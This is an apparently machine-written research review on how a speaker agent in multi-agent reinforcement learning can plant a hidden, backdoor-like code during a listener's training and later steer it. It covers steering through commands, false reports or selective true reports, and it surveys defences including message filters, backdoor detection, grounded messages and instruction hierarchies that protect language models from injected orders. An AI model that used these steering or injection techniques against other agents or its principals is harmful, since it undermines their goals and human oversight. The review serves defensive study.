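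The harm probably comes from interference, in which learning about one situation makes a network worse at another. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* that this can happen within a single game. They took agents whose scores had stopped improving and started a new copy of each from the point in the game where the original had stopped making progress. The copy had its own weights, so it could learn the rest of the game without making the original worse at the beginning.

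The copies made further progress in 75% of the games, and the median improvement across all games was 25%. Training the original agent for twice as long gave a median improvement of only 3.3%, and doubling the capacity of its network gave 7.4%. In Breakout, learning about one part of the game often increased the agent's prediction errors in other parts. Lu and colleagues used this work to analyse their own listeners and concluded that harmful speakers interfere with the listener's function approximation, while helpful ones supply useful features.

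The simplified case shows how messages can do both. The table shows how a single training step in state 1 changes the listener's scores. The score in state −1 should fall, because the right action there is to go left.

| Speaker's code during training | Change in the score in state 1 | Change in the score in state −1 | Effect on what the listener does in state −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | +1 | −1 | Helpful |
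| Copies the state twice | +3 | −3 | More helpful |
| Always sends 1 twice | +3 | +1 | Harmful |

The constant messages make the two states look more alike to the listener, so it wrongly applies what it learns in one to the other. After four steps in state 1 and one in state −1, the listener still goes right in both. Without messages, one step in either state would have been enough to learn the whole task. If the listener meets both states equally often, what it learns about the constant messages cancels out, and it ends up with the correct policy, though more slowly than it would without messages.

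Irrelevant inputs can greatly reduce an agent's return even if no one has optimised them to do so. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, added up to 100 such inputs to the observations of agents learning simulated movement tasks. In a version of Reacher, an agent that received only the relevant inputs averaged a return of 925. A standard agent that received everything averaged 748 with the easiest set of added inputs, 12 with the medium set and 8 with the hardest. The effect varied by task, and in a walking task only the hardest set clearly reduced the return. These inputs weren't messages, but the experiments show that standard algorithms don't reliably learn to ignore inputs they don't need.

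### Control after training

The experiments on control used Cartpole, Pendulum and Reacher, but not Breakout. Each listener first learned its normal task while receiving the training-time messages, and generally did well at it. The researchers then switched to the other message function without further training. The speaker now had its own goal, which was to bring the cart to a chosen position, hold the pendulum at a chosen angle or move the robot arm to a different target.

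The listeners began to pursue the speaker's goal immediately. Lu and colleagues compared the speaker's score with that of an agent trained to pursue the same goal by choosing the actions itself. The two scores were close, even though the speaker could act only through the listener.

The speaker overrode the listener's own goal more in Reacher than in Cartpole. A Cartpole listener can balance the pole at one position as well as at another, so the speaker mostly had to choose among outcomes that met the listener's goal. In Reacher, moving the arm to the speaker's target generally meant giving up the listener's own target. The Reacher result is therefore better evidence that the messages can override the listener's learned goal.

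To test whether the training-time messages mattered, Lu and colleagues replaced the function that generated them with a random one and trained only the later speaker. The speaker then had less control over the listener. The optimised training-time messages had therefore helped to create the listener's responses to new messages, which were not just an accident of its network.

A random function can still leave the speaker some control, as the simplified case shows. Suppose that during training each of the two messages follows a randomly chosen rule: copy the state, reverse it, always send 1 or always send −1. If the listener meets both states equally often, it learns to ignore a constant message but respond to a copied or reversed one. A later speaker that knew these rules would get its target 75% of the time on average, if the listener breaks ties at random. It would get its target every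 time if both messages had copied the state during training, and half the time if it had no influence.

### Why the listener doesn't ignore the messages

These results contradict the argument by Jaques and colleagues that a listener can ignore messages that aren't useful, so only useful ones can have influence. They acknowledged that an agent might use its physical actions to influence others in uncooperative ways, but thought a message channel didn't have this problem.

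A listener in a Cheap Talk MDP could act perfectly while ignoring every message, but training doesn't necessarily produce that listener. Training favours whatever earns reward on the inputs the listener receives, and a policy that relies on the messages can earn as much as one that relies on the state. In the simplified case, the weights on the messages grow exactly as fast as the weight on the state. The listener can therefore learn to respond to messages that never improved its decisions, and the speaker can later use that response to control it.

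The results don't contradict Jaques and colleagues' experiments, where agents could see only part of the environment, so messages could contain something useful, and listeners kept learning while the speakers changed. Lu and colleagues also tried a speaker that kept updating while the listener was learning, and the listener learned to ignore it. Jaques and colleagues' argument may therefore hold for speakers that try to gain influence during the listener's own training run. The speakers that succeeded used a fixed code that they had developed beforehand, over the lifetimes of many earlier listeners.

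Agents can also form such habits without a speaker. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent's own policy can create misleading correlations. If the agent always follows the same route through a predictable environment, for example, it can tell where it is just as well from a clock as from its surroundings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that such shortcuts work on the agent's usual routes but fail when something forces it onto a different one. In a Cheap Talk MDP, the speaker can design the misleading correlation and later choose when to break it.

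### How much the speaker needs

The speaker improves only after whole training runs, so it must be able to train very many listeners in simulation before it meets the one it wants to control. This is feasible for Cartpole, where a listener learns quickly, but would require far more computation for a system that takes weeks to train.

The method also needs practice listeners that closely resemble the real one. The speakers practised on listeners with the same learning algorithm and task as the final listener. If a real listener used a different network or algorithm, the code might not have the same effect. The speaker's messages must reach the listener throughout its training and afterwards. A speaker who gained access to the channel only after training would probably have less control, as happened when the training-time messages were random.

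No direct replication or extension seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether this kind of control is possible in larger tasks. The closest recent work, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), applies the two-level idea to language models that play simple payoff games. One agent updates its weights only at the end of a trial, after its opponent has updated several times. But unlike the speaker, this agent plays the game and can affect its opponent's rewards directly, so its success would not show that messages alone are enough.

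### Defending the listener

Removing the channel is a complete defence in a Cheap Talk MDP. The listener can still earn the best possible return, though it loses the faster learning a helpful speaker could provide. But it is hard to know whether the messages are unnecessary. In the basic speaker-listener task, the listener can't find its goal without them, and in a large system a designer may not know which inputs a speaker controls. In the TalkRL interview, Foerster treated defence in real-world settings as an open question.

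Automatic filters for irrelevant inputs may not catch these messages. Liu and colleagues' method has the agent take random actions and keeps only the inputs whose behaviour changes as a result. In 11 of 12 settings with added irrelevant inputs, agents that used it matched the return of agents given only the relevant inputs. In the Reacher task with the hardest set of added inputs, it raised the average return from 8 to 907. But a message computed from the state would probably pass the test, because it changes whenever the agent's actions change the relevant part of the state.

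*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) instead trains an agent to keep the information that predicts its rewards. The method targets visual distractions such as background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. A message that copies part of the state can predict rewards as well as the state does, so this criterion alone does not favour the state over the message.

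A more suitable test would check whether a message adds anything to the rest of the observation. If a designer can predict every message from the other inputs, the listener doesn't need the messages and the designer can remove them. The designer could also replace the messages with random ones during part of the training, so that they stop matching the state. In the simplified case, a listener that received fully random messages would put no weight on the channel on average. Randomizing the messages would also destroy any useful information in them, so it suits only channels that the listener can do without.

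Designers can also look for the planted responses after training. Security researchers call such a response a backdoor. The agent behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, switches it to behaviour an attacker chose. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defends agents while they are running, in single-agent, competitive and cooperative settings. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) protects agents that have already been trained, using Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible sequences of moves. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that an attacker who controls the simulator can also plant a backdoor without changing the rewards.

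Backdoor triggers in this literature include small patches in an image and particular sequences of an opponent's moves. The speaker in a Cheap Talk MDP has a more flexible backdoor, since it can keep adjusting its messages to the state and use them to pursue different goals. A designer could test for such a backdoor by freezing the listener, holding the state fixed and varying the messages, including ones that never occurred in that state during training. If the listener already sees the full state, its actions should stay the same.

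## Which constraints on the speaker and the channel limit control?

Most listeners need the channel, so removing it is rarely an option. Designers can instead restrict what the speaker learns to pursue, what its messages contain, or how much it can send and when. Researchers designed most of these restrictions to improve performance or make messages more readable, and hardly anyone has tested them against a speaker with its own goals. How each restriction works still indicates a good deal about which kinds of control it would block.

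### Training the speaker to predict

A speaker learns to steer because its reward depends on what the listener does. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2025) weakened that link. In its system, called CORAL, an Information Agent sends messages and a Control Agent acts. The Control Agent learns from the task reward. The Information Agent learns mainly to predict what will happen next, and no policy gradient reaches it from the Control Agent.

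Both agents receive the same partial observation, so the speaker has no privileged view of the world. It does have a memory of the last four observations, as well as experience from seven kinds of grid-world task. Each message is a list of 32 numbers. During this first stage of training, the Information Agent minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inf}}$$

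The dynamics loss makes the message useful for prediction. From the message $m_t$ and the Control Agent's action alone, the Information Agent has to predict the next reward $r'$, the next observation $o'$ and whether the episode will end ($d'$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r'-\hat{r}')^2 + \|o'-\hat{o}'\|^2 + \text{BCE}(\hat{d}',d')\big]$$

Hats mark predictions, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened. The coherence loss requires each message, together with the action, to predict the next message, $m'$:

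$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|m'-\hat{m}'\|^2\big]$$

The influence loss rewards messages that change the Control Agent's policy $\pi$, compared with a blank message of zeros:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inf}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\big[U_t\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|o_t,0)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o_t,m_t)\big)\big]$$

The weight $U_t$ estimates how much the Control Agent benefited. It averages how much the message raised the Control Agent's own estimate of its return and how much better than expected its action turned out, after rescaling both to be comparable. If the average is negative, $U_t$ is zero.

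After this stage, the researchers froze the Information Agent and paired it with a new Control Agent that started from random weights on unfamiliar tasks. They compared the new Control Agent with an agent that learned alone using PPO, running each method 30 times. The table gives the average number of steps an agent took to reach 90% of the best performance, counting only the runs that reached that level.

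| Task | CORAL, million steps | PPO, million steps | CORAL, successful runs | PPO, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door (8 by 8) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Cross a room with obstacles | 1.3 | 1.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid moving balls (6 by 6) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 97% |
| Get past lava | 0.3 | 0.4 | 95% | 95% |
| Cross an empty room (16 by 16) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
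| Avoid moving balls (16 by 16) | 7.0 | 7.9 | 45% | 36% |

CORAL's messages made learning faster in most tasks. A PPO agent with a transformer, the kind of network that gives CORAL's speaker its memory, learned more slowly than plain PPO in every task, so memory alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison excludes the 50 million steps of the first stage, although a single speaker served all six tasks.

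### How separate is the speaker?

Unlike the dynamics loss, the influence loss trains the speaker to favor some listener actions over others, and it reintroduces much of what the separation removed. Computing how a change in the message would change the Control Agent's policy requires sending gradients back through that agent's network. Martinez and colleagues block the gradient through $U_t$, but $U_t$ depends on the task reward, so the reward still affects the size of each update.

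The loss also favours messages that leave the listener little choice. Suppose the Control Agent goes left or right with equal probability after a blank message. A message that makes it go left 60% of the time scores 0.03 bits of influence. The score rises to 0.74 bits at 90% and 2.33 bits at 99%, and it grows without limit as the probability of going right approaches zero. The score is the same whether the message makes the correct action or the wrong one more likely. Only $U_t$ distinguishes the two cases, and because $U_t$ can't be negative, the loss doesn't penalise a harmful shift.

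The speaker serves the listener only because $U_t$ measures the listener's benefit. If a designer used someone else's benefit, the same loss would train the speaker to steer the Control Agent for that person's benefit. The dynamics loss would still require the message to carry predictive information, but the message's 32 numbers have more than enough capacity to carry a command as well.

Removing the influence loss slowed learning or lowered final performance in some tasks but not all, so a designer worried about steering could drop it and accept a moderate loss in learning speed or performance. Removing the coherence loss hurt performance in every task. While new Control Agents were learning, influence rose at first and fell once their policies had settled. Martinez and colleagues take this to mean that messages exert strong influence only when the agent is uncertain. But the frozen speaker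 receives only observations and has no information about the listener's uncertainty, so the decline must come from changes in the listener. Random messages had the most influence, but they did not help the agent learn.

Freezing the speaker prevents it from adapting to a particular listener and gives the listener time to learn how useful the messages are, but it doesn't undo what the speaker learned earlier. The speaker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* also used a fixed code while its listener trained, and it had learned to control listeners by training on earlier ones. CORAL resembles the helpful version of that speaker, since both compute their messages from what the listener already sees and both speed up learning. A harmful speaker could use the same arrangement to slow learning.

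### Paying for the truth

A designer can also keep the speaker's goal and add a reward for honesty. This reward targets individual false statements, whereas obedience constraints hold only on average. *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (2021) describes bots that learn to book trips by talking to each other. Such bots can drift into a secret language, for example by using the name of one city to mean another. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded the passenger bot for telling the truth as well as for a completed booking. The bots learned to earn the full reward without any human dialogues to imitate.

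In that task, both bots were rewarded when the booking succeeded, so a small reward for truth could determine which code they used. If the speaker's goal conflicts with the listener's, the reward must exceed what the speaker could gain by lying. In the letter game, where each hire is worth 1 to the professor, a reward of less than 1 for each honest letter would not stop the professor from recommending weak students to a trusting employer. The designer must also know the truth to reward it, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere.

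Peer prediction rewards each agent by comparing its report with other agents' reports about the same or similar things, so it can be used when the truth is unknown. Many versions make honest reporting an equilibrium, but results for settings with several tasks usually assume that each agent uses the same strategy on every task, which rules out learning. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) removes this assumption for one such mechanism. It proves that agents converge to truthful reporting if they use certain reward-based learning algorithms that also meet a condition on how fully they exploit what they have learned.

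In this setting, an agent's reward depends solely on comparing reports. A speaker that also benefits from what the listener does next has another incentive, which the reward for its report would have to outweigh. Peer prediction also needs more than one informed speaker. Neither rewarding truth nor comparing reports directly addresses commands, since "go left" is not a claim about the world.

### Messages tied to what the speaker sees

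A stricter approach prevents the speaker from choosing what its messages mean. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained each agent to compress its observation into a message from which a second network could reconstruct the observation's main features. The message network learned only to minimise the reconstruction error, while listeners learned from reward how to use the messages.

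They tested this on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and have to name the category of the other agent's photograph. In the second, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search for a goal. The first two columns show average reward, and the last shows how many steps the search took.

| How the messages were trained | Naming photographs | Opening doors | Finding the goal, steps |
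|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| By task reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| By task reward, with signalling and listening biases | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| By reconstruction only | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

When Lin and colleagues used reward to train a message policy on top of the reconstructed features, performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in the third. The restriction therefore improved performance, which agrees with the planning theorem that agents with a shared goal need only send their observations. It also made learning easier, because the messages already had meaning before any listener had learned to respond to them.

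The XOR task shows why reconstruction discourages commands. Suppose the speaker sees its own bit $s$ and the listener's bit $c$, but can send only one bit. The table gives the average squared error in reconstructing both bits from the message alone.

| Message | Reconstruction error | How often the listener can act correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ (a useful report) | 1/4 | Always |
| $c$ (a useless report) | 1/4 | Half the time |
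| $s$ XOR $c$ (a command) | 1/2 | Always |

The command reveals nothing about either bit on its own, so its reconstruction error is as large as that of an empty message. A speaker trained to minimize this error would therefore send one of the two reports instead. But both reports have the same error, because the error doesn't depend on what the listener already knows. If the channel is too small for the whole observation, the message may therefore leave out what the listener needs.

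This protection lasts only as long as the designer controls the speaker's network. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent learned to send false maps once its encoder was trained on its own reward. Lin and colleagues tested only cooperative teams, but they warn that adversaries could use better communication to lie or manipulate other agents. An agent that moves can also influence its messages without changing the encoder, by choosing where to look. For example, a self-interested agent could avoid places it doesn't want to report.

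### Comparing messages about the same situation

An agent that encodes only its own observation may develop a code that differs from its teammates'. Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, instead trained agents to send similar messages when they were in the same situation. For each message $m$, let $H$ be the other messages that any agent sent at about the same time in the same episode, using a window of five steps. Let $K$ be all the other messages in the batch, including those from other episodes. The loss is

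$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\log\frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k\in K}\exp(m\cdot k/\eta)}$$

The product $m\cdot h$ is large when two messages are similar, and $\eta$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates similar messages from different ones. Minimising the loss pulls messages from the same situation together and pushes messages from different episodes apart. As with reconstruction, the network that produces the messages does not learn from reward.

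Lo and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify the general location of a hidden goal from an agent's message alone. It was right 91.28% of the time for messages trained contrastively, 76.14% for messages trained by reconstruction and 68.15% for DIAL. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also gave different agents the same observations and measured how similar their messages were, on a scale where 1 means the messages point in exactly the same direction. Across three tasks, the averages were 0.92 to 0.98 for contrastive training, 0.80 to 0.89 for reconstruction and 0.50 to 0.69 for DIAL. Adding DIAL's gradients to the contrastive training generally made performance worse.

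A shared code makes false messages easier to recognise, since a listener can compare them with what it would have sent itself. The loss also discourages commands that change at every step, because it makes messages from neighbouring steps more similar. It would not discourage a command that stays the same for a long stretch, such as "keep going left". The loss does not depend on whether messages are true. It rewards agents for agreeing with one another and for distinguishing one episode from the next, so if only one speaker is informed, no other agent can contradict it. The experiments covered only cooperative teams.

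### Messages in human language

Words with fixed meanings let people read the messages, and a designer can leave out words for commands. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote a small language for each task, with rules that turn any observation into a correct description. In a hunting task, agents can state that there is prey to the north, but the language has no word for "go". The agents learned to produce these descriptions from examples while learning to act.

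In all five tasks, these agents outperformed three kinds of agents that invented their own codes. Their messages averaged only 1.19 words, and the agents did about as well as those whose descriptions came directly from the rules. Agents that sent each other their raw observations did worse, even though such messages contain more information. Toquebiau and colleagues attribute this to the messages being uncompressed and therefore harder to learn from.

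One of their tests, meant to show that people could talk to the agents, also shows how easily a false report steers them. The researchers put trained agents in an empty arena and told them about prey that did not exist. After a report of prey to the north, the agents moved north more often than they did without a message. The effect was weaker for reports of prey to the west, partly because these agents already tended to move that way. Taking the word "go" out of the language removed the explicit command, but someone could still send the agents north by reporting prey there. The training examples penalise false descriptions only while the speaker is learning, and afterwards the channel accepts any sentence in the language, including false ones.

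### What a true message can leave out

Even a speaker that can never lie may have considerable control if it can choose which facts to mention. Suppose a crate may contain a key and may contain a battery, each with probability 1/2. The speaker sees what is inside. The listener needs one of the two items, and only the listener knows which. If the listener opens the crate, it gains 1 if the item it needs is there and loses 1/2 if not. If it leaves the crate shut, it gets nothing. The speaker wants the listener to open the crate.

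A full report takes two bits, one for each item. It gives the listener all the speaker's information but doesn't determine what the listener does. When the crate contains only a key, a listener opens the crate if it needs a key but not if it needs a battery.

Now suppose the speaker mentions only the items that are present. The listener was trained with an earlier speaker, which left out facts at random, so it treats an unmentioned item as equally likely to be present or absent. Opening the crate is then worth $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$ on average, so the listener opens it.

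| What is in the crate | Full report | Who opens the crate after a full report | Selective report | Who opens the crate after a selective report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Key, battery | Either listener | Key, battery | Either listener |
| Key only | Key, no battery | Only one that needs a key | Key | Either listener |
| Battery only | No key, battery | Only one that needs a battery | Battery | Either listener |
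| Neither | No key, no battery | Neither listener | Nothing | Either listener |

With full reports, the listener opens half of the crates and earns 1/2 on average. With selective reports, it opens all of them and earns 1/4, the same as with no messages. The speaker then always gets what it wants, without saying anything false or knowing what the listener needs.

A listener that learns the speaker's new habit can take silence to mean that the item is missing, so the selective report reveals as much as the full one. This inference stops working if the speaker often fails to see what is inside. Suppose the speaker misses each item's status with probability $q$, independently of whether the item is there. An unmentioned item is then present with probability $q/(1+q)$. Opening the crate is worthwhile if this probability exceeds 1/3, which happens when $q$ is above 1/2. At $q = 0.6$, the listener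 would earn 0.35 with honest reports. With selective reports, its best policy is to open every crate and earn 0.25, even if it knows the speaker's reporting rule.

A speaker can also control how often it helps. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, the sender commits before each episode to a probability of telling the receiver which action is best for the receiver. This probability is its entire policy, so the sender can influence the receiver only through how often it helps.

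Training on reconstruction leaves a speaker much less room to steer the listener by reporting selectively, because it penalises the speaker for omitting anything it could have encoded. Lin and colleagues list their agents' indiscriminate sharing of what they see as a drawback, since some tasks need more selective communication. But letting the speaker choose what to mention makes this kind of steering possible again.

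### Smaller vocabularies

A speaker with a vocabulary of $k$ symbols can bring about at most $k$ different responses in any one situation, so its influence on the next action is at most $\log_2 k$ bits. With four symbols, for example, it cannot choose freely among five moves. The vocabulary size restricts the speaker much less over several steps, because two messages of four symbols each allow 16 combinations. A designer who wants to limit control over a whole episode has to limit the total number of bits the speaker can send.

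Even a limit on the total number of bits can't block control while still allowing help when the listener knows nothing about its goal. If the goal is equally likely to be any of $N$ places, an honest speaker needs $\log_2 N$ bits to tell the listener which one it is. A speaker with its own goal needs the same number of bits to send the listener to a place of its choice, so any limit tight enough to stop this speaker also stops the honest one.

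Limiting the channel protects a listener more when the listener has its own information and needs little from the speaker. If the listener has already narrowed 64 possible goals down to two, one bit is enough to help it. A speaker limited to one bit can produce only two responses in that situation, even though it might want to send the listener to any of the 64 goals.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, tested many vocabulary sizes to find out whether agents could manage with messages that people could interpret. In a simple coordination game, performance generally improved with vocabulary size, but it dropped when agents chose each message from more than 128 separate symbols. In a task where robots carried a package together, agents with 256 symbols did worse than agents without a channel. In a hunting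 task, a classifier usually predicted a listener's action from its incoming messages more accurately when the vocabulary was larger. This is consistent with small vocabularies giving speakers less influence, although something else could have caused both the messages and the actions.

A readable vocabulary also makes it easier for an outsider to send messages through the channel. In one experiment, Li and colleagues let a person choose one agent's messages from 16 symbols, using a chart that showed when agents normally sent each one. The team did slightly worse than when the agent chose its own messages but better than with random ones. This person was trying to help the team, but the chart would also be useful to someone with a different goal.

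Tight limits on each message can also encourage commands. A narrow channel may have room for the next move but not for the target, as on the 8 by 8 grid. Experiments with listeners that must ask for messages suggest that commands may have an advantage even when the channel has enough room for reports.

### Listeners that have to ask

Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, studied ways to make agents communicate less. A listener has to find a goal in one of the four corners of a maze, and can reach it by turning left or right at two junctions. The speaker sees the whole maze and has five symbols, one of which counts as silence. In the basic version, the listener receives a message at every step. In another, it receives one only if it stood still on the previous step, so it must give up a move for each message.

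Listeners that had to ask for messages learned to solve the maze about as reliably as those that received them all the time. They asked 2.06 times per episode on average when they could see the three cells in front of them, and 9.76 times when they could see nothing. The best possible averages for listeners without memory were two and nine. Penalizing the speaker for each message worked less well. A fixed penalty discouraged speakers from sending messages early in training, so few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. A penalty that started at zero and rose gradually avoided this problem but barely reduced the number of messages.

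The symbols came to stand for moves, but the same symbol could mean different moves in different places, such as "go forward" in a corridor and "turn right" at a junction. Listeners with memory could have asked once, anywhere in the maze, where the goal was, but they still asked at the junctions. Kalinowska and colleagues conclude that messages are easier to learn from when the listener can act on them immediately.

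In another experiment, the speaker chose one of five symbols at the start, and the listener received it at every step. One symbol was enough to identify any of the four corners, but even the best pairs learned to indicate only the first turn, or whether the goal was on the left or the right. They needed at least 12 steps instead of nine. When the speaker could send three symbols at the start, the best pair learned a separate message for each corner, though slowly. Channel capacity therefore can't explain why the pairs with one symbol didn't learn to report the goal's full location.

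The speaker's potential control did not fall when the listener asked for messages less often. The listener makes its two requests at the only two places where it has a real choice, and two left-or-right instructions are enough to send it to any of the four corners. The messages it no longer requested had told it to walk along a corridor, where it had nowhere else to go.

The listener benefits from being able to stop asking. Each request uses up a move, so a listener that is still learning has reason to stop once the answers are no longer worth the delay. Requiring the listener to give up a move for each message might also protect it in a Cheap Talk MDP, because it would probably learn to do without messages it doesn't need. No one seems to have tested this, and the listener could keep asking for a while if the messages help it learn.

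A charge on the speaker does not offer this protection. Garrido-Merchán notes that economists distinguish costly signals, which they regard as credible, from cheap talk. But a cost makes a message credible only if false messages cost more than true ones, or are worth less to the sender. A fixed charge per message is the same for both, so it does not deter a speaker with a lot to gain from lying.

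### How the constraints compare

The table shows how each constraint would affect a speaker with its own goals. These judgements are based mostly on how the methods work, because the experiments used speakers that shared the listener's interests.

| Constraint | Does it stop commands? | Does it stop false reports? | Does it stop selective reports? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the speaker to predict, as in CORAL | No, because the influence loss rewards strong shifts in the listener's policy | Partly, because messages must help to predict what happens | Partly, for facts that affect the next step | Faster learning |
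| Rewarding truth | No | Yes, if the reward exceeds the gain from lying | No | Preventing secret languages |
| Peer prediction | No | Under certain conditions, with several informed speakers | No | Obtaining truthful reports |
| Reconstructing observations | Largely, while the encoder stays as trained | Yes, while the encoder stays as trained | Largely, if the channel is wide enough | Performance |
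| Matching messages about the same situation | Partly, if the commands change often | Only if other agents can contradict them | No | Performance |
| Descriptions in human language | Only explicit ones | During training, but not afterwards | Only if the rules require complete descriptions | Performance and readability |
| Small vocabularies | No, and they may favour commands | No | No, because they force the speaker to leave things out | Readability |
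| Making the listener ask | No, but the listener can stop asking | No | No | Fewer messages |

None of these methods was designed mainly to limit a speaker's control over a listener. Truth rewards and peer prediction come closest because both aim at honest messages, but they do not restrict commands or omissions. This fits Garrido-Merchán's observation that reinforcement learning researchers mostly ask whether a useful code will emerge.

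The clearest attempt to prevent commands changes the listener rather than the speaker or the channel. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, argue that feeding messages straight into the listener's policy gives the speaker too much influence, and that rewarding influence makes this worse, so that messages become "merely commands". Their listener turns each message into a prediction of what it would see, then acts on that prediction as though it had seen it. The method assumes a trustworthy speaker, so a false report would mislead the listener as much as a false observation would. They acknowledge that in their test task, where the listener chooses between two corridors, it makes little difference whether a message means "go left" or "the flag is down the left corridor".

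Combining some of these constraints could offset their weaknesses. An encoder trained on reconstruction discourages commands and omissions but works only if no one changes it, so a designer could freeze it and keep its weights out of the speaker's control. If the listener then had to ask for reports, it could decide when they are worth having. The speaker could still choose where to look, and the channel would need to be wide to keep the speaker from leaving out facts that matter. This design also gives up the speaker's ability to work out what the listener should do, which is a loss when the speaker knows more and the listener can't make good use of a report.

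## Does the problem change when the agents are language models?

Symbols in a learned channel start out meaningless, and a listener comes to obey them only after long training. Language models do not need this training because their developers have already trained them to follow written instructions, so one model's sentence can work as a command the first time another model reads it. In the XOR task, a commanding code could develop only if the speaker saw the listener's bit $c$ during training. A language model that reads "answer 1" may answer 1, so the speaker does not need to know $c$.

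Language models also learn in training who is entitled to give orders, and they can refuse. Whether a teammate can command a model therefore depends largely on how the model distinguishes orders from information and whose orders it ranks highest.

### One stream for orders and information

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request, retrieved documents and teammates' messages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that separators, role labels and written warnings help but don't create a hard boundary between instructions and data. Filtering by vocabulary wouldn't work either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 ordinary user messages and found that 61.5%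 to 82.3% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages.

Some designers label the messages. The schema in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) marks each one as "inform", "request", "propose" or one of several other types, much as the markers in Chen's signalling game separate reports from commands. But the software writes the label into the receiving model's prompt as more text, and a message labelled "inform" can still contain an order. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) says that most frameworks for teams of language models let agents act on messages without verification.

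The layout of the input can determine which instruction a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), when two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72.42% to 94.66% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. That share fell considerably when the lines were in separate messages. A teammate's control over a model may therefore depend on where the software inserts the teammate's text.

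Toquebiau and colleagues could leave the word "go" out of the language they taught their agents. No one can do that with a general language model, so developers have tried to limit which instructions it follows.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the language models of its time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. OpenAI's current version ranks four sources, from highest to lowest: the system message, the application's developer, the user, and the output of tools such as search engines.

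Guo, Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Number the sources from the highest rank down, and let $A_i$ be the set of responses that source $i$ would accept. Let $R_i$ be the set still open after source $i$, starting with $R_0$, which contains every possible response. Then

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap A_i, \quad \text{unless that set is empty, in which case } R_i = R_{i-1}$$

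Each source can narrow down the responses that the higher ranks left open, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave none.

Suppose a listener has five moves: up, down, left, right and stay. The system message forbids moving down, the user forbids staying, and a teammate's text ranks lowest. If the teammate orders the listener down, the listener ignores it. If the teammate orders it left, the order is compatible with the other two instructions, so left becomes the only acceptable move. The teammate can still choose freely among three moves, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of control. This ranking also doesn't prevent false reports from steering the listener, because a report isn't an instruction. If the user asks the listener to go to the goal, the teammate can lie about where the goal is.

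To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues had a second model write low-ranking messages designed to make the first break a high-ranking rule. A short program checked whether each response followed the rule, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that did. For GPT-5-Mini, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attempts to the model's replies, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The drawbacks were small. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

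None of the four ranks is for other agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test with 2,688 scenarios, likewise covers only conflicts between system and user and between user and tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, include other agents among the sources of instructions and argue that a few fixed ranks can't express how far to trust each source. They attach a privilege number to every instruction and tell the model that when instructions conflict, it should follow the one with the smaller number. On 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels, the best models of early 2026 scored below 50%, and GPT-5.4 scored about 40%.

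That score is less bad than it looks, because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and the coding tasks have six on average. A model that satisfied each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 40% of these tasks even if all its code worked. The strict score is still the relevant one for an agent that has to respect several restrictions at once.

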